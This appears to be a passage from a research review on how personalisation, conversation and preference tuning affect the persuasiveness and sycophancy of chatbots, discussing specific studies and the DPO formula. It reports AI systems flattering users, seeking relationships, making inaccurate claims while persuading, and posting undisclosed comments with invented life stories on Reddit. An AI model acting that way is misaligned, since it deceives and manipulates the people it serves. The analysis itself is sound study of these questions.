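The second experiment, with 642 people, reused GPT-4.5's posts but had ordinary Americans write the human ones. They wrote the personalised posts for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. This time, correct profiles helped. Matched posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, general posts 11.1% and falsely personalised posts 11.0%. Falsely personalised posts thus raised almost as much as general ones, although Caffier and colleagues write in their discussion that the falsely personalised posts again did worse.

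That description fits the ratings better. In the second experiment, people rated the matched and general versions of GPT-4.5's posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale) and the falsely personalised version less so (4.55). A fundraiser relying on these ratings would conclude that personalisation can only do harm, whereas the donations suggest a benefit and hardly any risk. The comparison is inexact because the donation figures combine human and GPT-4.5 posts. Still, across all the posts in this experiment, rated persuasiveness and donations had a correlation of only 0.38.

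Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers belonged to the groups they were addressing. This could explain an improvement in the human-written posts but not in GPT-4.5's posts, which had not changed. The benefit of personalisation did not differ significantly between human-written and GPT-4.5 posts, so chance may account for part of the difference between the experiments.

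The sums were also tiny, since an increase from 11.1% to 13.7% of ten cents is only about a quarter of a cent. All six charities competed for the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether personalised appeals make people more generous or just divert money from other charities.

Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use general appeals when they doubt their data. How accurate the data must be depends on how much a matched message gains and a mismatched one loses. With the invented scores of 60 for a matched message, 55 for a general one and 48 for a mismatched one, a correct profile gains 5 points over the general message and a wrong one loses 7. Tailoring then does better on average only if the profile is right more than about 58% of the time. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, a wrong profile lost almost nothing, so tailoring based on even a poor guess would have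 increased donations.

### Openness, neuroticism and the right message for a product

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared how different readers responded to the same advert. GPT-3.5 wrote two one-line adverts for an invented "Xphone", one aimed at people high in openness and the other at people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and distress. The researchers added two adverts by human writers and showed each of 400 people one of the four. People high in openness liked GPT-3.5's openness advert more than other readers did (4.14 against 3.71 on a five-point scale) and said they were more likely to buy the phone. The neuroticism advert did not have this effect. Its intended readers were, if anything, less inclined to buy than other people (3.77 against 4.15), though the difference was not significant. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that appealing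 to anxious people's worries may make them more cautious.

People high in openness may be keener on new phones in general, in which case they would have rated almost any Xphone advert highly. The researchers could not check this because they did not include a general advert. Their second experiment, with 800 people, dropped personalisation and used AI adverts based on common persuasion principles, such as expert authority or popularity. People preferred these to human-made adverts 59.1% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the AI adverts in the first experiment. But the second experiment also used newer, better models and AI-generated images as well as text, so the improvement does not show that general appeals work better than personalised ones.

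Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, looked at what a model leaves out when it writes for a personality. In their first experiment, 189 people in China compared messages about smartwatches or flu vaccination that GPT-4 had written for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching the message to the reader's trait had a clear effect in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait: conscientious people preferred the vaccination message written for them. The smartwatch advert for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it does, while the advert for less open people listed health data, calls and payments. Readers on average preferred the practical version.

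When Xu and colleagues told the model which features every message had to mention and let only the style vary, they found matching effects across several traits and topics. But people also generally preferred a lively, sociable message for a music festival and a warm, kindly one for a donation, regardless of their own personality. This casts some doubt on the assumption that different people need different messages, because it suggests that a model can improve its messages a good deal by fitting the style to the topic, even without any information about the reader.

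It is less clear that changing a message's style, but not its arguments, changes opinions. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the tailored political messages differed from the general ones mainly in style. When GPT-4o summarised the main argument of each message in a sentence, the summaries of tailored and general messages overlapped heavily, although the full texts differed. As the previous section described, the tailored messages did not clearly change attitudes more than the general ones. In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues instead asked people to compare two messages side by side and say which would influence them more. People can notice a difference in style more easily this way than when they read a single message and then state an opinion.

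### How little the reviews can settle

Reviews of the research include few experiments that could resolve the disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled twelve comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found models and humans about equally persuasive overall. Only one comparison involved personalisation, so the review could not estimate what personalisation adds. That comparison came from a live debate in which GPT-4 had some facts about its opponent, and none of the single written messages in the review was personalised. The review included only studies that compared a model with human persuaders, which excludes experiments such as those by Matz and colleagues and by Hackenburg and Margetts, where a model wrote both the tailored and the comparison messages. It therefore understates how much research exists on tailoring, but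 it does show that researchers had rarely compared personalised AI persuasion with human persuasion by May 2025, when the search ended.

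## Is a chatbot more persuasive in conversation when it knows about the listener?

The live debate in that review comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and three colleagues. A profile could add less to a conversation than to a single message such as an advert, because a debater also hears what the listener thinks and can change course after each reply. It could also add more, because a persuader with several turns has more chances to use it.

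### Ten minutes against GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States between December 2023 and April 2024. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers randomly matched each participant with another participant or with GPT-4, and assigned a proposition to debate (for example, that students should have to wear school uniforms) and a side to defend. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In half of the debates, one side also received the other's personal details. When GPT-4 received them, the researchers instructed it to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

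When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans who had no such details (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the humans', which could be chance, since the interval runs from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. Human debaters who received the details did slightly worse than those who didn't, also possibly by chance. They had to read and use the information within the same few minutes, which may have hindered them more than it helped.

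The 81.2% therefore reflects both replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 a profile. Some later work credits the whole figure to the profile. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. For that reason, its experiment uses personalised texts from every model it compares and neutral texts for the control group, so it can't show what personalisation contributes. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives a figure of 81.7%, based on 820 participants and the same comparison with human debates.

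We can estimate the profile's effect by dividing the odds ratio for GPT-4 with personal details (1.812) by the ratio for GPT-4 without them (1.219), which gives 1.49, or odds about 49% higher. Salvi and colleagues tested this difference directly, with 150 people in each of the two groups, and found it only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). They write that personalised GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the general version, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

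Both percentages are increases in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. A 50% chance means odds of 1, so an 81.2% increase raises the odds to 1.812 and the probability to 1.812 divided by 2.812, or 64.4%. Salvi and colleagues also report that when GPT-4 with personal details and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The same increase in odds would raise a 20% chance to 31%. The 49% increase in odds attributed to the profile alone would raise a 50% chance to about 60%.

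In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, people tended to finish the debate further towards the side they had been told to defend. Salvi and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that opinions harden when people express them or hear disagreement. The personal details may therefore have worked partly by preventing this hardening rather than by winning people over. On the topics where opinions were strongest, GPT-4 with personal details had a smaller advantage over human debaters (64.2%), which was no longer statistically significant.

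It is unclear how GPT-4 used the personal details. Its debates with and without them were very similar in length, tone, pronoun use and difficulty. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the difference lay in which issues GPT-4 raised, but they call this an open question.

### A small gain beside larger ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue with adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. As mentioned earlier, giving people facts was the best of eight strategies in these experiments. The study counts 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 separate individuals. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked with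 a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of using information about the user. The simplest was to add the person's starting score and written explanation to the prompt. They also trained some models further on highly persuasive earlier conversations, about half of which came with the user's score, explanation and nine other facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. Finally, they trained a "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the user saw the one predicted to change their opinion most. In half of these conversations, the reward model also had the user's personal information.

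On average, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Without it, the effect was 8.5 points, so the relative gain was about 5%. The three methods gave similar results, and none added more than one point in any experiment. The table compares this with the other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
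|---|---|---|
| Information about the user | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model with open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model with commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 (prediction for the largest models) |

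Information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, was closely related to persuasion. Each extra claim went with an increase of about 0.30 points, so having information about the user added roughly as much persuasion as one or two more claims. This conversion is approximate because the sets of instructions being compared also differed in other ways. The claims also didn't have to be true. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

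The abstract concludes that post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training on text, matters more than personalisation. This is clear for the open-source models and for the two versions of GPT-4o, although outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between those versions. With commercial models, the researchers' own reward model added only 0.63 points, not much more than the 0.43 for personal information. Someone who can only use a commercial chatbot as supplied would make it most persuasive by telling it to supply facts.

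Two of the eight strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, also fitted the argument to the listener. Both were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing may have done worse because a model that spends its first turns asking questions has fewer left for evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues add that such methods may work better when a human uses them, for instance if people find an AI less empathetic.

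### Polish voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature* in December 2025, also compared the persuasive effect of a profile of the listener with that of facts. In its experiments, voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, the chatbot received voters' written reasons for their preference before the conversation, according to Brewminate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that Donald Trump's supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking with a chatbot that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking with one that favoured him.

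The Polish experiment, with 2,118 voters, included a version of the chatbot without personalisation. With the standard version, people who talked with the chatbot supporting Karol Nawrocki ended up 9.9 points closer to him, on a 100-point scale between the candidates, than those who talked with the one supporting Rafał Trzaskowski. Each group had moved about five points from its starting position. Removing personalisation narrowed the gap by an estimated 1.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from narrowing it by 6.0 points to widening it by 2.9. Telling the chatbot to avoid facts narrowed the gap by 7.7 points (3.7 to 11.8).

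Facts clearly mattered in this experiment. It is uncertain whether personalisation did, because the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a benefit of several points. The small benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found is well within that range, so the two studies don't conflict.

The results for voting intentions were less clear. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the standard chatbot on his side raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the chatbot on the other side. Removing personalisation lowered this effect by 5.2 points, a statistically significant drop large enough to eliminate it. But the effect was also lower with the other two altered versions, one without facts and one that Lin and colleagues call "non-specific". Because all three altered versions did worse, the standard group may simply have had an unusually high result. Nawrocki's supporters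 showed no such pattern, and removing personalisation changed their estimate in the opposite direction, though not significantly. Personalisation also made no clear difference to which candidate people said they would vote for.

### Concerns about genetically modified food

Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, varied the information a chatbot received about its users. They asked 813 people in China, most of them young, urban and university-educated, about genetically modified food. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, then answered the participants' questions as an expert. For one group, the chatbot had no information about the user. For the others, it had the user's demographic details, the user's view of the risks, or both.

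Attitudes became more favourable in all four groups, rising on average from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. The study had no control group that skipped the chat, so some of this rise could come from answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Demographic details added 0.06 points to the rise and the view of the risks added 0.11, but neither effect was statistically significant. Both together added 0.19 points (P = 0.03). Xi and colleagues conclude that personalisation works when it combines superficial facts about a person with beliefs more closely related to the issue.

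The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The researchers compared three kinds of personalisation with the general chatbot, and a common correction for three comparisons would require a P value below about 0.017. In their statistical model, which adjusts for differences such as age and trust in science, the group with both kinds of information began 0.16 points below the general group and finished only 0.04 points above it, so most of its extra rise closed the initial gap.

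The study also reports that the combined profile made the chatbot more persuasive to people who already saw little risk in these foods, but not to those who saw more. The estimated gain was 0.26 points for the first group, which was statistically significant, and 0.16 for the second, which wasn't. The difference between these gains is small compared with the uncertainty in each, so it would be premature to conclude that personalisation doesn't work on people who are more worried about these foods.

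Participants who used a personalised chatbot rated the experience more highly but, as with the adverts in the previous section, these ratings don't show that they changed their minds.

### Why the results differ

Researchers summarise this evidence differently. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, which presents a framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, reports that existing research commonly finds individualised messages do better than generic ones. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that personalisation helps, but think other factors probably matter more. The disagreement is partly about the size of the effect, since a benefit of half a point is consistent with both statements.

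The choice of comparison explains some of the rest. Salvi and colleagues' best-known figure compares GPT-4 with members of the public who had a few minutes to type an argument for a side they hadn't chosen. The other experiments compare a chatbot with the same chatbot without information about the listener, which isolates the effect of that information. Argyle and colleagues tested both tailoring and conversation but tailored only their single messages, so their finding that neither clearly beat a general message doesn't show whether a profile helps during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their larger study, did find a benefit from conversation itself. Talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed opinions by about three points more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

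Results also depend on how persuasion is measured. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models persuade clients with different personas, found that models did much better when they could see the client's full profile. But another language model judged the attempts, and personalisation was one of the qualities it scored. A model with the profile could therefore be expected to score well whether or not it would change a real person's mind.

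Across these experiments, richer information did not go with a larger effect. GPT-4 had only six demographic facts in the debates, and the estimated benefit was large. The models in the *Science* study had the user's exact starting position and the reasons for it, in some cases with nine more facts, and the benefit was tiny. None of these studies used months of private messages or a detailed psychological history, so they can't show what such records would add.

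A better explanation may be that people reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk. The user from the first section, for example, can't decide whether to confront the colleague who took credit for his analysis. A chatbot without a profile might suggest a private conversation. If he replies that he is on probation and can't risk a row, the chatbot now has the fact that a profile would have supplied. In these trials, a "non-personalised" chatbot had no information about the person in advance, but it could still tailor its later answers to what they said. The trials therefore measure how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it has information about the person from the start.

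How much it helps to know about the listener in advance depends on what the conversation reveals. Every participant in the genetically modified food experiment began by stating a concern, so even the general chatbot could address that concern from its first reply. In the *Science* study, conversations lasted seven turns on average, which gave people plenty of time to say why they disagreed. In the debates with GPT-4, however, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to defend. Someone who favoured school uniforms might have spent ten minutes arguing against them. Those arguments would have been a poor guide to the person's views, and details such as age and politics might have given GPT-4 information that the debate didn't.

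The instructions in those debates also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose a few points. If personal details help a model choose the point that will matter most to a listener, they should help most when it can make only a few. A chatbot that makes 25 factual claims in one conversation, as GPT-4o did when instructed to use information, will probably make that point even without them. This would fit the suspicion that GPT-4 used the details to select issues, but nobody has tested this explanation by varying both reply length and the profile in the same experiment.

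Chance is the simplest explanation for the gap between the studies. With 150 people in each group, the debate experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit from the profile. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because a modest estimate would not have reached significance. The true benefit in those debates may therefore have been well below 49%, and the gap may be smaller than it looks.

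All these trials used models released before mid-2025. Newer models may make better use of a profile, but they may also be better at working out what a person cares about from a few replies, which would make the profile less necessary.

### From paid participants to ordinary users

Participants in all of these experiments had a reason to keep reading, but people outside a study can close the window. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes research by Zhongren Chen of Yale University and colleagues, who tested political chatbots and other methods of persuasion in two experiments, the first with 5,150 people. They also examined how hard it is to get voters to engage with such a chatbot, and concluded that this difficulty greatly limits its effect in the real world.

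The conversations that changed opinions most were long and full of information, and many people may not want to have them in their free time. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this as perhaps the most important limit on their results. But they point out that their participants continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, even though they could have stopped after two turns and still received their fixed payment. This suggests that people found the conversations interesting once they had started, but it is weaker evidence of how many would start one.

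People in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Participants may have been more guarded than ordinary users, or they may have reported more change than they felt because they thought the researchers wanted it. They had also volunteered, and nobody measured how they voted, according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain. In a real campaign, voters would also hear the other side's arguments, whereas each voter in the experiments heard from one chatbot.

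Some of the change lasts. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues estimate that slightly more than a third remained after more than a month. These results don't show that anyone acted differently, but they make it less likely that participants were only being polite to the researchers, since there would be little reason to keep up the pretence for weeks.

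One experiment tested personalised arguments on people without their knowledge or consent. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions and publicly mark the replies that change their minds. For some comments, the researchers first used a language model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The experiment broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and some comments used invented personal histories, including that of a rape survivor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after strong criticism the researchers said they would not publish it.

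A draft that circulated at the time reported that personalised and general AI comments changed people's minds about equally often, and that both did so much more often than human comments. The similar results for the two kinds of AI comment agree with the larger controlled trials. But the draft was never peer reviewed, and people who post on this forum are also unusual because they have asked to hear the other side. The invented histories also make the comparison with humans hard to interpret, since an honest commenter can't choose the most useful life story for each argument.

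Hackenburg and colleagues argue that laboratory results can still be useful for comparing effects. Earlier research suggests that messages that work best with paid online participants also tend to work best in nationally representative samples. If so, the 8.5-point effect might shrink outside the experiment, but adding facts would still increase persuasion more than adding personal information.

That argument covers differences between samples of people who all receive the message, but not the choice to receive it. If a profile makes a chatbot more pleasant or useful, as the better ratings in the genetically modified food study suggest, people may use it more often and for longer. Personalisation could then increase a chatbot's total influence even if it made each conversation almost no more persuasive. Experiments that pay everyone to talk with the chatbot once can't detect this effect,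 so studies that follow users for days or weeks are better suited to it.

The difficulty of attracting voters to a political chatbot also matters less when people open a general assistant for their own reasons. In the voice conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), chatbots changed people's opinions even without instructions to persuade. The direction and size of the change depended on the chatbot's stance, and one stance had a particularly strong effect, even on people who initially opposed it. A general assistant may also gather far more information about its users than any chatbot in these trials had, because, as Kellogg Insight points out, people's chats are a new source of personal data.

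## How does training on users' preferences change what a model says?

The experiments described so far varied how much information an already trained model had about its user, whereas preference tuning changes the model itself. Whether this makes the model's answers more agreeable depends on which answers raters choose and how strongly training pushes the model towards those choices.

### From a choice to a change in the weights

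Preference tuning starts with pairs of answers from a model that can already hold a conversation. For the user whose colleague took credit for his analysis, answer A might take his side, while answer B might suggest first finding out what she told the department. Raters choose one answer from each of many such pairs, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones.

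The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's preferences in two stages. The developer first trains a separate network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people chose. The chat model then writes new answers, and training pushes it towards those with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the choices directly.

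Both methods usually assume that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a difference of 0.4 means 60%, and a difference of 2.2 means 90%. Given this assumption, one can work out which model would earn the best scores after paying the penalty for change. It is the starting model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its score. Rafailov and colleagues turned this result around. If a higher score makes an answer more probable, then the change in an answer's probability reveals its score, and training can fit those changes to the raters' choices. For one pair of answers, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is:

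loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β (beta) controls how close the model stays to the starting model.

At first the two models are identical, so the part in square brackets is zero, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β at 1, but only to 0.63 with β at 0.1. With a small β, training has to change the probabilities much more to get the same reduction, so the model can move further from where it started. Training also makes larger adjustments for pairs where the model's implied scores still rank the rejected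 answer higher.

The training loss does not include the rater's reason for choosing one answer over another. The chosen answer may have seemed kinder, clearer or just longer, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever features the chosen answers tend to share.

### A vector for each user

Ordinary DPO pools everyone's choices. If 70 of 100 raters choose answer A, the best-fitting scores imply a 70% chance that any given person prefers A, including the 30 who chose B. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, compare this to majority voting and propose a personalised form of DPO. For each user, training also learns a vector, which is a list of numbers that the system places before the prompt as if it were a few extra words. The loss becomes:

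loss = α × (DPO loss with the user's own vector) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic vector)

α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part. The first part fits the model to that user's choices. The second uses everyone's choices to train a generic vector for people who haven't rated anything. In one version, a user's vector is the generic one plus a personal offset, so training only has to learn how that person differs from the rest.

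### How a 60% preference can become 58 to 1

Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two answers 60% of the time. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give a formula for what a model would do if training met its objective perfectly, whether by DPO or RLHF:

new odds = old odds × (share choosing the answer / share choosing the other)^(1/β)

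The two shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so their ratio is 1.5. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the power 10 is about 58. A model that was equally likely to write either answer would now write the agreeable one about 58 times as often as the other, or about 98% of the time. A model that initially wrote the agreeable answer 10% of the time would now write it about 87% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β. The odds would rise by a factor of only 2.25 at a β of 0.5, and by a factor of 1.5 at a β of 1, which matches the ratio among the raters. With a small β, the tuned model gives almost everyone the answer that a modest majority liked better, instead of reproducing the mix of opinions among raters.

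In practice, preference training usually falls far short of perfect optimisation. Chen and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets. Perfect optimisation would have raised that figure by 19 to 59 percentage points. They also used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion weights. Training had corrected fewer than 10% of the model's initially wrong rankings when it began to overfit, improving on the training examples but getting worse on new ones.

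Much of the effect of preference training depends on the starting model. If the model initially gives the preferred answer a probability a thousand times lower than the alternative, training can multiply the odds by 50 and still leave the preferred answer twenty times less likely. The training loss can also fall a long way without correcting any wrong rankings, because training can widen the gap in pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Most datasets record only a single rater's choice or the majority's choice for each pair, so training has to infer a 60% preference from many different but similar pairs.

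The formula also assumes that training can set the probability of every answer independently, but in a real network a change to one weight affects many answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers. Raters like B best, A second and C least, but most of the recorded comparisons are between A and C. The model has only one adjustable weight, and changing it to make A more likely makes B less likely. Training therefore raises the probability of A over C and lowers that of B, the best answer. This can happen even with unlimited, error-free data. The example shows that tuning can reverse a preference, but large models have billions of weights, so it doesn't show that this happens often.

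The figure of 58 is therefore a limit in an ideal case. It shows how strongly the objective can favour a slight preference, but it doesn't predict how a particular chatbot will behave.

### When tuning increases sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when tuning a model on users' preferences will increase it. A little tuning will make the model agree with a user's false belief more often if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the user, and less often if they score lower. Stronger tuning depends more on the very highest scores, so a few agreeable answers with exceptional scores can make agreement more common even when corrections score higher on average. Tuning has little to amplify if the model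 almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, and more accurate on the rest. The effect of this procedure on sycophancy therefore depends on what the reward model learned from its raters.

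### Four models, judged blind

The largest test of personalised tuning with real users is Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, an earlier project called PRISM had asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to talk with language models and rate their answers. About two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already tuned on general preference data.
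- The pooled model was the base model after further DPO training on all the PRISM ratings together.
- The individually tuned model used the personalised loss, with a vector for each participant.
- The prompted model had no further training but received a written profile. Depending on the participant, the profile contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings, and the model was either the 8B version or a larger 70B one.

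Participants typed one opening message, saw replies from all four models side by side without knowing which model wrote which, and chose a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They did this four times: on any topic, on something related to their values, on something controversial, and on their emotional wellbeing.

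| Model | Chosen after first reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly price people would pay, compared with base | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

People preferred both tuned models to the base model. The odds that they would choose the individually tuned model's first reply were 1.46 times those for the base model, and the odds for the pooled model were 1.31 times as high. After full conversations, the odds of being ranked first were 1.7 times the base model's for the individually tuned model and 1.6 times for the pooled model. The advantage was similar on all four kinds of topic, even though the training data included no conversations about emotional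 wellbeing.

Tuning a model on a person's own ratings added little to tuning it on everyone's. The individually tuned model scored 1.46 points higher than the model tuned on everyone's ratings, a statistically significant but small difference. Its lead in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the two models' chances of being ranked first did not differ significantly.

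People may want much the same things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model was already partly personalised, because people with different tastes ask about different things, and a model can learn which style suits which kind of question. PRISM had collected only about 46 ratings per person, and more might have revealed larger differences between people.

The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence against written profiles in general, because the models were small and Kirk and colleagues did not try to find the best prompts. Profiles with only demographic facts received an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those that included a summary of the person's preferences and 65 for the individually tuned model. The profile's content therefore seems to have mattered.

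### Longer, friendlier and more flattering

Some of the tuned models' advantage came from length. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of people choosing it. PRISM tried to limit this problem by asking the original models to keep their answers under 50 words, but tuning on the resulting ratings still produced longer replies.

When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the base model on choices, rankings and ratings. The pooled model's advantage shrank more, and the prompted model was no longer significantly worse in choices or rankings. This adjustment is hard to interpret because longer replies may be better if they contain more useful detail, so adjusting for length may also remove some real differences in quality. Over a whole conversation, people may also get longer replies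 from a model because they already like it.

The style of the replies also changed. GPT-5.4, another language model, scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, meaning they presented themselves more as a friend than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. They also gave more specific answers (0.46 points higher) and took clear positions slightly less often (0.11 points lower).

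People rewarded most of these changes. Among replies of similar length, ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes that tuning produced gives a rough contribution of about 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. Flattery therefore probably helped the tuned models, but it wasn't the main reason participants preferred them.

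These figures are correlations, since nobody varied the traits one at a time. The rises in sycophancy and relationship-seeking were also not adjusted for reply length, and longer replies have more room for compliments. Because the comparison combined the two tuned models, it can't show whether a person's own vector made the answers more flattering than pooled tuning did.

In conversations with at least three user messages, more sycophantic user messages tended to precede more sycophantic replies, and sycophantic replies tended to precede slightly more sycophantic user messages.

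### Whether raters reward flattery

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a less uniform pattern than people simply liking flattery and tuning giving them more of it. They examined three large sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, in which paid workers picked the more helpful answer; Chatbot Arena, in which visitors to a website voted between models; and Community Alignment, which recorded choices from people in five countries. They used a language model to assess how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

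Preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable on average than rejected ones. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise that the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. But in Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was larger when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims (23.4 points) than when they made valid factual ones (14.2 points). In Community Alignment, the corresponding gap for invalid claims was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The effect of human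 feedback on sycophancy therefore seems to depend on who the raters are, what they are discussing and what instructions they have.

Even a weak average preference could matter if tuning amplifies it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the worked example. In the ideal case with β at 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35, compared with only 2.7 for the 52.5% in Community Alignment. This calculation is crude because it treats thousands of different pairs as one, and agreeable answers may have won for other reasons, such as being correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the choices without training a model on them, so their results don't establish how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

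PRISM's participants rated answers to their own questions, which may have made them more likely to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most in this situation, because they may share whatever mistake the question contains. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by having strangers rate the same answers.

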